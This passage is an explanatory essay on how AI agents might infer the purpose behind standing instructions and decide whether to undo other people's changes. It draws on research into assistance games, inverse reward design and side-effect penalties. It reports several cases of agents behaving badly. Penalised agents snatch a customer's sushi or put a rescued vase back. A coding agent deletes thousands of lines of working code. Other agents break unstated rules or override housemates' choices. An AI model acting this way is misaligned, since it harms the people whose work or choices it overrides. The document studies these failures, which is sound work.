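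If the agent skips the reminder, it should do so only while the extension lasts. Greenawalt thinks Kent should go back to buying chicken for soup when rationing ends. Similarly, a client who still hasn't paid after the new due date should get a reminder the following Monday.

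## How can an agent work out which reading was meant?

To decide whether to follow an instruction's exact words, an agent must estimate how likely it is that the instruction-giver wants something else. In Greenawalt's example, Kent puts the chance that Georgia meant Tuesday at 55%, but the example doesn't explain how anyone would arrive at such a number. AI researchers have proposed a method in which the agent treats the instruction's purpose as unknown, and uses the words and what people do afterwards as evidence about it.

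### Bayes' rule and the porch light

The agent starts by listing the purposes the instruction might serve. Suppose "Turn off the porch light at 11 every night" has only two possible purposes. One is to avoid waste, since nobody normally needs the light after 11. The other is to keep the porch dark, perhaps because the light shines into a neighbour's bedroom. The first purpose leaves room for exceptions, while the second calls for something close to the upkeep reading.

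The agent then gives each purpose a prior, which is its probability before the agent looks at the evidence. Let these be 0.8 for "nobody needs it after 11" and 0.2 for "it must be dark". (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Next, the agent estimates how likely the instruction-giver would have been to use these words under each purpose, and how likely each later event would be. Bayes' rule combines the estimates:

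P(purpose | words, events) ∝ P(purpose) × P(words | purpose) × P(events | purpose, words)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent scales the results until they add up to 1.

An agent can easily read too much into the wording. The person who gave the instruction was probably picturing an ordinary night on which nobody else touched the switch, and for such a night a person with either purpose might well say "turn off the porch light at 11". The words are about equally likely under both purposes, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

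Now suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the instruction-giver was thinking about late guests. It would then reason that someone who only wanted to avoid waste would probably have added "unless somebody needs it". If the agent puts the chance of seeing the instruction without that exception at 0.2 under the first purpose and 0.9 under the second, the probability of the first purpose drops from 0.8 to 0.47. The agent now slightly favours the strict rule because the exception is missing, but it is missing only because the instruction-giver never thought about guests.

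At 10:55, a housemate switches the light on. Say that a housemate who knows the rule, and why it exists, would do this with a chance of 0.3 if nobody normally needs the light and 0.03 if it must be dark. Then:

- Nobody needs it after 11: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- It must be dark: 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006
- Probability of the first purpose: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.006) ≈ 0.98

How much the agent can learn from the light being switched on depends on what the housemate knows about the rule. A housemate who has never heard of it would be just as likely to switch the light on under either purpose, so the probability of the first purpose stays at about 0.8. If the agent thinks the housemate is as likely to know the rule as not, the chance that they would switch the light on under "it must be dark" is the average of 0.03 and 0.3, or 0.165, and the probability of the first purpose rises to 0.88.

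This calculation is about why the rule exists, not whether anyone needs the light tonight. If a housemate switches the light on, that is good evidence that someone needs it, even if the housemate knows nothing about the rule.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the general problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot therefore does better by learning the person's wishes, without adopting them as its own. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to help them get it, but shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

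"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the person and the robot have an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about what the person wants. This suggests that a long-running agent could carry its probabilities about those wishes from run to run without reviewing every earlier run. But the proof assumes that the person's wishes never change. They may change over a year, so an agent that follows an instruction for that long would need to give evidence less weight as it ages.

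The paper also shows that people may act differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. In one example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, so if θ is 0.51, she barely prefers paperclips. If she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips. A robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. She would do better to make one of each to show that she has little preference, because the robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

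A housemate who knows about the agent might likewise use the porch switch to send it a message, while one who doesn't would use it only to light the steps. The message may also be dishonest. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people with different wishes, some of them may have a reason to mislead it.

### Words written for a different world

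*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest account of why an agent should judge words against the world the speaker had in mind. The "words" here are a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes for a robot. In the paper's example, Alice writes one for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't foresee that the robot might meet lava, so her formula has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

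Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants. A formula that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour on the maps she was picturing, so the agent can't infer her attitude to lava from which one she chose.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular formula if it would lead to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the world she has in mind:

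P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here w̃ is the reward function she wrote, w\* is the one she wants, and M̃ is the world she pictured. V is the expected value, measured by w\*, of a robot following w̃ in M̃. β represents how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\*, given that she wrote w̃ for M̃. The world the robot is now in doesn't appear in the formula.

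In a standing instruction, other actors take the place of the lava. If the person giving the instruction was picturing a fridge that nobody else fills, "order two litres" and "make sure there are two litres" would have led to the same deliveries, so the choice of "order" is little evidence for the act reading. "Order two litres even if there's some left" would be much stronger evidence, because the person must have been thinking about leftover milk.

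The experiments used small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The robot combined its inferences with risk-averse planning, choosing the route that does best under the worst reward function it still considered plausible. It entered the lava much less often than a robot that followed the formula literally. This also worked when the robot had no label for lava and relied on 50 raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the robot relied on a classifier that could label each square only as one of the three familiar kinds of terrain.

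Another test closely resembles the unpaid invoices. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's formula relied on one sensor, but the robot couldn't tell whether she would have preferred the other, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, "unpaid" and "overdue" describe the same invoices until a colleague grants an extension. An agent that reasoned like this robot would send reminders about invoices that are both unpaid and overdue, and treat the rest as unclear.

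Risk-averse planning applies less well to standing instructions than the inference does. The robot could drive around the lava, but an agent with a standing instruction often has no safe option, since sending the reminder and not sending it can both be mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

An agent can narrow down the purpose further by comparing several instructions from the same person. If someone has told the agent to pause the vegetable box whenever the household is away, they probably don't want milk delivered to an empty flat either. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes this approach with reward functions that a designer wrote separately for different settings. It interprets each one in its own setting, then combines them.

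### Evidence in how people leave things

People also reveal what they want by how they leave their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which is more likely if she has been taking care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) has a similar example, a carpet so pristine that people must have been avoiding stepping on it.

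Their method considers every past that could have led to the present state. If s₀ is what the robot sees when it starts and θ stands for what Alice wants, then:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all pasts that end in s₀, of p(past | θ)

The robot looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable, and combines it with its stated task.

Shah and colleagues ran six tests in simple grid worlds. The robot passed five using the method, but only one when it followed the stated task alone. In one test, the robot had no stated task, but it saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and started picking apples. In another, its only stated task was to reach a door. It saw that a toy train was running and that one of two batteries was gone, inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and supplied the remaining battery. A robot penalised for every change to its surroundings would have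 let the train stop.

The robot failed the test in which the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. When the robot was uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided the vase.

The robot also had to assume how long Alice had been acting. It learned little if it assumed too short a time. If it assumed too long, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at finding tasks, because it inferred that someone who had picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't care much about apples. Similarly, if a housemate switches the porch light on late twice in their first week, that suggests a regular need, while twice in three years suggests very little.

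In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated robot bodies and reproduced a specific skill from a single state. In both papers, though, the robot makes its inference from a world that only people have shaped. A long-running agent has that advantage only before its first run. After a month, the porch is dark every morning because the agent turned the light off, so treating this as evidence that the household likes the dark would be circular.

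### Combining words and actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a program that infers a person's goal from their words and actions together. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for the two of them to reach the goal, carries out their own part more or less efficiently, and sometimes mentions a few important steps aloud. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely the person's actions would be and uses a language model to estimate how likely their words would be. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected effort across all the goals that remain plausible.

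In a household example, a person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS infers from the plates that the person wants three of each. In a puzzle game where players need coloured keys to reach gems, the person asks for one red key, but the gem is behind two red doors, so CLIPS fetches two keys.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem game, which has four possible goals, and on 25 household problems, which have 6 to 12. They also gave the gem problems to 100 people, who each answered 15. The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the person's true goal.

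| Method | Gem game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a 2023 model that reads images | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

No method could get a perfect score of 1, because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal. In the gem game, 97% of the help CLIPS chose was correct, compared with 83% for people and 65% for a program that carried out the literal request as efficiently as it could. CLIPS's judgments about goals also correlated strongly with the average human judgment (r = 0.93).

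Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant might mistakenly treat its own behaviour as evidence about what the person wants. If it hasn't moved so far, it could conclude that the person must be pursuing a goal that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this error by updating only on the person's actions and treating its own as interventions from outside. The error matters even more for standing instructions than for the puzzles they studied. An agent that has skipped three milk orders should not take the lack of orders as a sign that the household no longer wants milk.

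The results show that words and actions together can reveal much more than either alone, at least in small worlds with a known list of goals. They don't cover a purpose someone had months ago, or a third person who changes things for their own reasons.

### How well do language models infer what nobody said?

Today's agents mostly rely on a language model's judgment, without an explicit list of purposes and probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from information in a prompt, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined a language model with explicit inference about goals. The combination was more accurate overall than the other text-based models tested on 300 scenarios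 about what someone searching an apartment was looking for. So a model can probably do the porch light calculation if it has the right tools, and the harder part is choosing sensible purposes and probabilities.

The most informative test of that ability began with a joke question in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. But a model might answer "drive" just because it seems safer, without having thought about the car. To account for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, such as changing a couch to a lamp that a person can carry.

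Human raters chose the more demanding action 96% of the time when the constraint applied and 10% of the time when it didn't. The figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Li and colleagues scored models by subtracting the second percentage from the first, which is similar to the J measure suggested earlier for standing down. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, at 0.88 against 0.87, but Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep, which inflates the raters' score.

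An agent with this tendency might skip invoice reminders even for clients who have no extension.

Prompts that tell a model to think about goals first have produced mixed results. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model never answered correctly without added instructions, but was right 85% of the time when it had to set out the situation and the task before answering. In a follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same technique scored 100% on its own but only 0% and 30% inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products. An agent's standing instructions are usually part of a long prompt like these.

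Both studies used a single question with no paired version, so they can't distinguish better reasoning from a stronger habit of answering "drive". Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to test three similar prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.04.

Models also fail to look for the information they need. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks, each with requirements that the user didn't mention but the agent could discover. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earbuds to listen to a podcast, and the agent should notice that the sound is set almost entirely to one side. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The rate for everyday requests is probably higher, because the researchers kept only tasks that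 at least one leading model had failed and another had passed.

In 156 partial failures, agents often acted without checking things like the calendar. They also changed settings without considering whether the change should be temporary, much like permanently removing a client from the reminders after one extension.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when instructions leave things out. It tested five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks, with 20,160 runs in total. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, 25.0% when the goal was vague and 12.5% when it was missing. When the instructions omitted the rules about what the agent could do, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke at least one rule every time. Some of the omitted rules may have been impossible to guess, so these violations don't necessarily reflect poor inference.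 Agents that stopped to ask got no reply, which lowered the scores for unclear goals.

Agents also seem to give little weight to the harm a mistake could cause. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the instructions for 69 families of software maintenance tasks and found that cues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected agents' behaviour. They mostly acted on the wrong target when the instruction left the target unclear.

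### Where inference can go wrong

The true purpose may not be on the agent's list. Suppose the porch rule exists because the light fitting overheats. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the purposes on the list, so the agent would still reach 98% for "nobody needs it after 11" and could leave the light on all night. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also relied on a full list, having CLIPS go through every possible goal one by one.

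One response is to give the agent a longer list of possible goals. Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly had about ten or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Computing the best strategy is still hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning as too slow for a robot to do while it is working, though it gives exact solutions for cases where a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. For repeated interactions, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that guarantee about 63% of the best achievable result in the long run, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

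The agent could also reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it gives this a prior of 0.1, shrinks the other two priors in proportion, and assumes a 0.1 chance that the housemate would switch the light on if the reason is something else. The first purpose then reaches 0.93, and "something else" falls to 0.04 even though it is the truth. Adding "something else" helps only a little here because nothing strange has happened. A better warning sign is an event that is unlikely under every purpose on the list. For example, if the instruction-giver comes home and anxiously touches the lamp to check whether it is hot, the agent should doubt its list.

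Another difficulty is that people act carelessly. If there is a 5% chance that any housemate would hit the switch by accident, the 0.98 falls to 0.94, and with a 20% chance it falls to 0.89. Random mistakes like these are fairly easy to include, and β serves a similar purpose in the formula for Alice's reward function. Systematic mistakes are harder, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, because the same misunderstanding can produce the same behaviour every night.

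If an agent assumes the housemate knows the rule and treats each night as new evidence, it will be over 99.9% sure of the first purpose after three switch-ons. If it instead allows an even chance that the housemate has never heard of the rule, it will be 88% sure after one switch-on and only 89% sure after three. More switch-ons will never raise the figure above 89%, because the housemate's ignorance of the rule would explain all of them. The agent should therefore treat what the housemate knows as uncertain too.

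The most serious objection is that an agent could use a confident but wrong inference to justify ignoring plain words. Shah and colleagues raise a similar worry that their own method might lead a robot to perform a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set. The danger is more than theoretical because current models tend to find constraints that aren't there.

The wording of an instruction is also evidence of its purpose. Suppose the instruction had been "turn off the porch light at 11 every night, even if someone is outside". A person who only wanted to avoid waste would be unlikely to say that. If these words have a probability of 0.01 under this first purpose and 0.5 under the second, the probability of the first purpose after the housemate's switch-on is 0.44, down from 0.98. An agent that ignores such an explicit sentence has put the wrong probabilities into Bayes' rule.

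But the agent supplies those probabilities itself, so it also needs limits that don't depend on them. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what people want left alone from the tasks they are pursuing. The robot would infer the first from its surroundings and take its own task from the instruction. With the milk order, the agent could then skip a delivery the household doesn't need, but couldn't start buying yoghurt just because a housemate seems to like it.

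The agent can also check whether its decision depends on the numbers it is least sure of. The first purpose has a probability between 0.8 and 0.98, depending on what the housemate knows. Assume that someone does need the light tonight. By the formula given earlier, if wrongly leaving the light on is less than 4 times as bad as wrongly turning it off, the agent should leave it on for any probability in that range. If it is more than 40 times as bad, the agent should always turn the light off. Between those ratios, the right decision depends on whether the housemate knows the rule, and the agent may need to ask.

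## Should the agent put back what someone else has changed?

An agent may know why the porch light goes off at 11 but not what to do when a housemate switches it back on at 11:10. Turning it off again would be interference, which means preventing or undoing other actors' changes. AI safety researchers treat interference as a fault, and some found that a penalty meant to make agents more careful could lead them to interfere.

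### A penalty for side effects

A side effect is a change that the agent's task didn't call for, such as a vase broken on the way across a room. Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't break, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty. At each step the agent receives:

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the shortcut adds little reward, but it still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

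The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Never acted: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- Not acted at this step: the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did up to now, but nothing at this step.

One test takes place in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish.

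Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With the starting-state baseline, the agent so had a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, and it did this under two of the three distance measures. Under the third, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so the agent gained nothing by interfering. With either of the other baselines, the agent nearly always left the customer's food alone.

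A household agent that uses the starting-state baseline would treat the state of the home on the afternoon of installation as correct. If the porch light was off then, the agent could have a reason to turn it off whenever anyone switched it on, even at 8 in the evening, and even if no one had given it an instruction about the light.

The never-acted baseline causes a different problem, which the researchers call offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A porch-light agent might likewise turn the light off at 11 and on again a minute later, because the light would have stayed on if the agent had never existed.

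Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems. If a housemate turns the light on at 11:10, it would stay on without the agent's involvement, so the agent gets a penalty for turning it off but not for leaving it on. Later work still uses this baseline. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines it with theory of mind, or reasoning about what others think and want.

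But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a weakness in using a baseline where the agent does nothing from the current moment on. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the coming breakage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent has no reason to prevent it. They recommended comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted, and designing the task reward so that the agent gains nothing by offsetting.

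That comparison gets harder the longer an agent is in service. If an agent has ordered milk for a year, we can't assume the household would have had no milk without it, because somebody would have gone to the shop.

### Future tasks and other people's interests

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done afterwards, such as putting flowers in a vase that the agent has broken. They therefore rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This reward alone made the agent interfere in the sushi restaurant, because no future task can involve sushi that a customer has eaten.

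They fixed this by giving credit only for tasks that would also have been achievable by default, for instance if the agent had done nothing. In a world without chance events, the credit for each future task is:

min(value from the actual state, value from the default state)

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the default value of a sushi task is zero, and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Interference fell from once per episode to none, and from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05 in an approximate version of the method that can handle larger problems.

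The paper also gives a formal test for a bad incentive, which is to set the task reward to zero and check whether the agent could still do better by departing from its default behaviour. If it could, it has a reason to interfere that doesn't come from the task. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method passes this test in worlds without chance events. They were unsure how to extend it to cases like a person who knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent would need to know what that person was going to do on this visit, and it would have the same difficulty with a housemate.

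An agent can also directly consider what other people want. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes the expected reward of others in the agent's reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. The table shows the rewards after training.

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
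|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.01 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.01 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key, which spares the second agent a loss of 90. Very little concern for the second agent is enough to make the first agent return it, and more concern only changes which agent waits.

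Too much concern for one person can hurt another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example in which Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her flowers. An agent that gives her interests a weight of 1 walks around them. At a weight of 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence to protect them, which forces Bob to take the long way round.

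The 2024 paper also describes a robot chef in a shared dorm kitchen that shouldn't finish the milk if others may need some later. To do this, the robot needs to know roughly what the others want and how much weight to give each of them. The 2021 paper leaves open how to get realistic estimates of what people want, and acknowledges that suitable weights may be hard to determine.

Several agents can also cause harm together that none would have caused alone, as when two agents each order the week's milk. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses such cases by working out how much each agent contributed to the side effect.

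### Instructions that call for interference

These methods remove reasons to interfere that have nothing to do with the task, so they don't help much when the task itself is to undo what other people do. On the upkeep reading, the agent's task includes turning the porch light off again at 11:10. The 2020 definition of interference covers only departures from the default for some purpose other than the current task, so turning the light off wouldn't count as interference. Even with a penalty, the agent would override the housemate whenever the reward for a dark porch was larger than the penalty.

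An agent that could never undo other people's changes would do too little. Suppose the parent of a toddler tells an agent to keep the stair gate shut. When the gate is open, it is usually because someone opened it, so the instruction is useless if the agent can't shut it again. Sometimes the person giving the instruction even expects the agent to override deliberate choices. A parent who tells an agent to keep the games console off after 9 knows that the 14-year-old will turn it on.

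The bare instruction about the porch light gives the agent much less reason to override anyone, because it doesn't cover what should happen after 11. With instructions like this, the agent has to decide whether to respect each particular change.

### Signs that someone meant it

Timing is often good evidence that a change was deliberate. Someone who turns the porch light on at 11:10, ten minutes after the agent turned it off, probably noticed that the porch was dark and wanted it lit. They have also seen the instruction's effect, even if nobody told them about the instruction. If they turned the light back on a second time that evening after the agent had turned it off again, there would be little doubt that they meant to.

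The effort a change took is another sign of whether it was deliberate. People can bump a switch by accident, but they don't open an app, find the porch light and set it to stay on until 1 without meaning to.

The agent should also consider who made the change and whether they knew the rule. A visitor who deliberately props open a fire door for some air might gladly close it after learning why it should stay shut. A resident who knows the reason for a rule and breaks it anyway probably has a better reason for an exception. The agent should be slower to reverse the resident's change, unless the instruction exists to restrain that resident.

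The age of a change can be a reason to reverse it or to leave it alone. If someone turned on a light five minutes ago, they probably still need it, whereas a light that stayed on after Tuesday's guest left serves no purpose on Thursday. But people come to depend on old changes. If a colleague moved a shared folder in March and the whole team has saved files there since, an agent that moves it back in June will disrupt everyone's work.

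People also give the agent evidence when they undo its work. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested robots that move household objects without being asked. They simulated three households where a language model played the resident and could accept a robot's move, undo it or carry the object to where it was needed. They counted how many of the resident's usual actions the robot saved, then subtracted the actions the resident took to undo its moves.

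| Robot's method | Net actions saved |
|---|---|
| GAP, the researchers' method | 17.7% |
| SLaTe-PRO, an earlier method | 2.1% |
| STREAK, an earlier method | −159.9% |
| A language model asked what to move next | −174.5% |

When the language model controlled the robot, the extra work came to about 1.7 times the resident's normal number of actions. The two earlier methods had done well on recorded data, where nobody could respond to the robot, but they had no way to handle a resident who did. GAP learns how often the resident accepts each kind of move and becomes less likely to repeat a move the resident has rejected that day.

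GAP also multiplies the weight of each past rejection by 0.9 per day, so a rejection counts about half as much after a week. This would suit the porch light fairly well. If a housemate turns it back on for a late guest, the agent should leave it alone for the rest of the night but still follow the 11 o'clock instruction on later nights.

The study can't show how often real people would undo a robot's moves. The simulated resident had instructions to undo a move only if leaving the object there would be harmful or if the resident had no foreseeable use for it. The resident may therefore have accepted some moves only because putting the object back wasn't worth the trouble. People in real homes tolerate small annoyances too, so if a housemate stops turning the porch light back on, an agent shouldn't conclude that they approve of a dark porch.

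### What it costs to undo a change

The agent will often be unsure whether someone made a change on purpose, so it also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. The formula used for Kent's shopping applies here too. The agent compares the harm of wrongly undoing the change with the harm of wrongly leaving it, each multiplied by its probability.

The harm from wrongly undoing a change depends largely on how easily the person can restore it. A housemate can turn a light back on in a second, but software work can be much harder to recover. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, quotes a report of an eight-hour session in which an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The study also found 18 incidents in which agents damaged or replaced working features while pursuing an unrelated goal.

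Undoing a change can destroy information. Suppose a colleague changes an invoice's due date in the spreadsheet after agreeing to an extension by phone. An agent that restores the old date from its notes sends an unjustified reminder and erases the only written record of the agreement. The agent should at least save a copy of the changed version before it reverses anything it doesn't understand.

The harm can grow if the other person retaliates, as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did when they found their work undone. A housemate who has turned the light back on three times may remove the agent's access to it.

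### Who has a say over the thing changed

A deliberate change doesn't always come from someone entitled to make it. A housemate can decide about the lamp in their own bedroom, and the father who pays into his daughter's savings can decide how much he pays. The porch light belongs to everyone in the house, so neither the person who gave the instruction nor the housemate has an obvious right to decide about it alone.

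Smart-home products tend to settle this in favour of whoever set them up. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad (2017) observed in *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* that one family member often buys a device and ties it to their own account, although the whole home uses it. Most devices at the time gave each person either complete access or none. Geeng and Roesner (2019) found in *Who's In Control?* that the person who installed the devices had an outsized role in controlling them. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who configure a smart home "pilots" and the others "passengers", and note that pilots often end up with more control. At worst, a pilot can use the system to spy on the others or shut them out.

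If two housemates disagree about the porch light in person, they have to reach some arrangement. If one of them has an agent that resets the light whenever the other changes it, that person gets their way without having to discuss it. The agent has then given that person more power over a shared space than they had before. This is a good reason not to interpret an instruction as a request to keep restoring a setting unless it clearly calls for that.

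Homes could make these arrangements more explicit. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested an app in seven households for a month. It let people restrict who could control a device, for example by location, and notified them of activity in the home. Such settings would give an agent some evidence about who may change what, but they wouldn't show that everyone had agreed to them, since the pilot may have chosen them too.

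People also distinguish between using a shared thing and changing how it is set up. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), team members readily used AI agents their colleagues had created. One participant felt comfortable using everyone's agents but "did not want to update" them. Similarly, a housemate who turns on the porch light is using it tonight and probably isn't trying to cancel the instruction. The agent can leave the light on tonight without treating that as a new rule.

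At work, job roles often make it clearer who has authority over what. The colleague in charge of payment terms has authority over those terms, but no special authority over which clients the sales team invites to a dinner.

AI developers have written rules about whose instructions count. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models separates the people Claude acts for from everyone else. Claude should treat instructions from everyone else as information and need not obey them, but it should still care about those people's interests and wellbeing. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs.

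Under either approach, a housemate's note saying "leave the porch light on tonight" is excellent evidence that someone needs the light, though it isn't a command. The instruction-giver would probably want the agent to act on it. Under Anthropic's approach, the housemate's interest also counts in its own right. These rules help least when the instruction-giver clearly wants the light off and the housemate clearly wants it on, because someone then has to decide how much weight to give the housemate's interest.

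In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how models make choices of this kind, using 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with several possible actions that favour different values. In one scene, a robot has to clear boxes out of a storage area, but their owner has stopped to look through mementos. The robot could carry on, wait or do something else.

Han and colleagues tested ten models that can read images, most of them small. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave less weight to privacy. When told to put a particular value first, a model chose a matching action 65–80% of the time if its usual choice already served that value, but only 13–25% of the time if its usual choice served another. Guessing would give about 20%. Further training on the scenes raised one model's rate from 18% to 78% in cases where the instruction conflicted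 with its usual choice.

Han and colleagues' main results don't cover whether a robot should undo a resident's change, but they suggest that an instruction-giver can't rely on adding "my housemates' wishes come first" to an instruction, at least with small models like these. The habit of fitting in with people's routines might help the housemate with the porch light, but it could also make a robot too willing to leave the stair gate open.

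### Reverting only one's own changes

Some software developers avoid many of these judgments with a simple rule. In *Agent rules for git* (2025), Peter Steinberger tells coding agents to revert files only if they made the change themselves or someone explicitly asked them to. (Git is a program that records the history of a code project.) He tells agents to stop and coordinate if they are unsure about another agent's unfinished work, and adds that deleting other agents' work to silence an error "is never acceptable without explicit approval".

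Waiting before undoing someone else's change suits shared code well. Unfinished work often causes errors that disappear once its author finishes, so an error is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Leaving the file alone for an hour usually does little harm, while deleting work that nobody has saved to the project's history may destroy it for good.

Coordination is harder than the rule suggests. One person who commented on Steinberger's rules asked a coding agent which other agents were running, but it could see only its own session. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents tasks that required conflicting edits to the same code but had a joint solution. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of these task pairs when it received both tasks. Two agents working at once, each unaware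 of the other, produced a joint solution for 16%. Telling agents that a peer existed didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Some agents read messages too late, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

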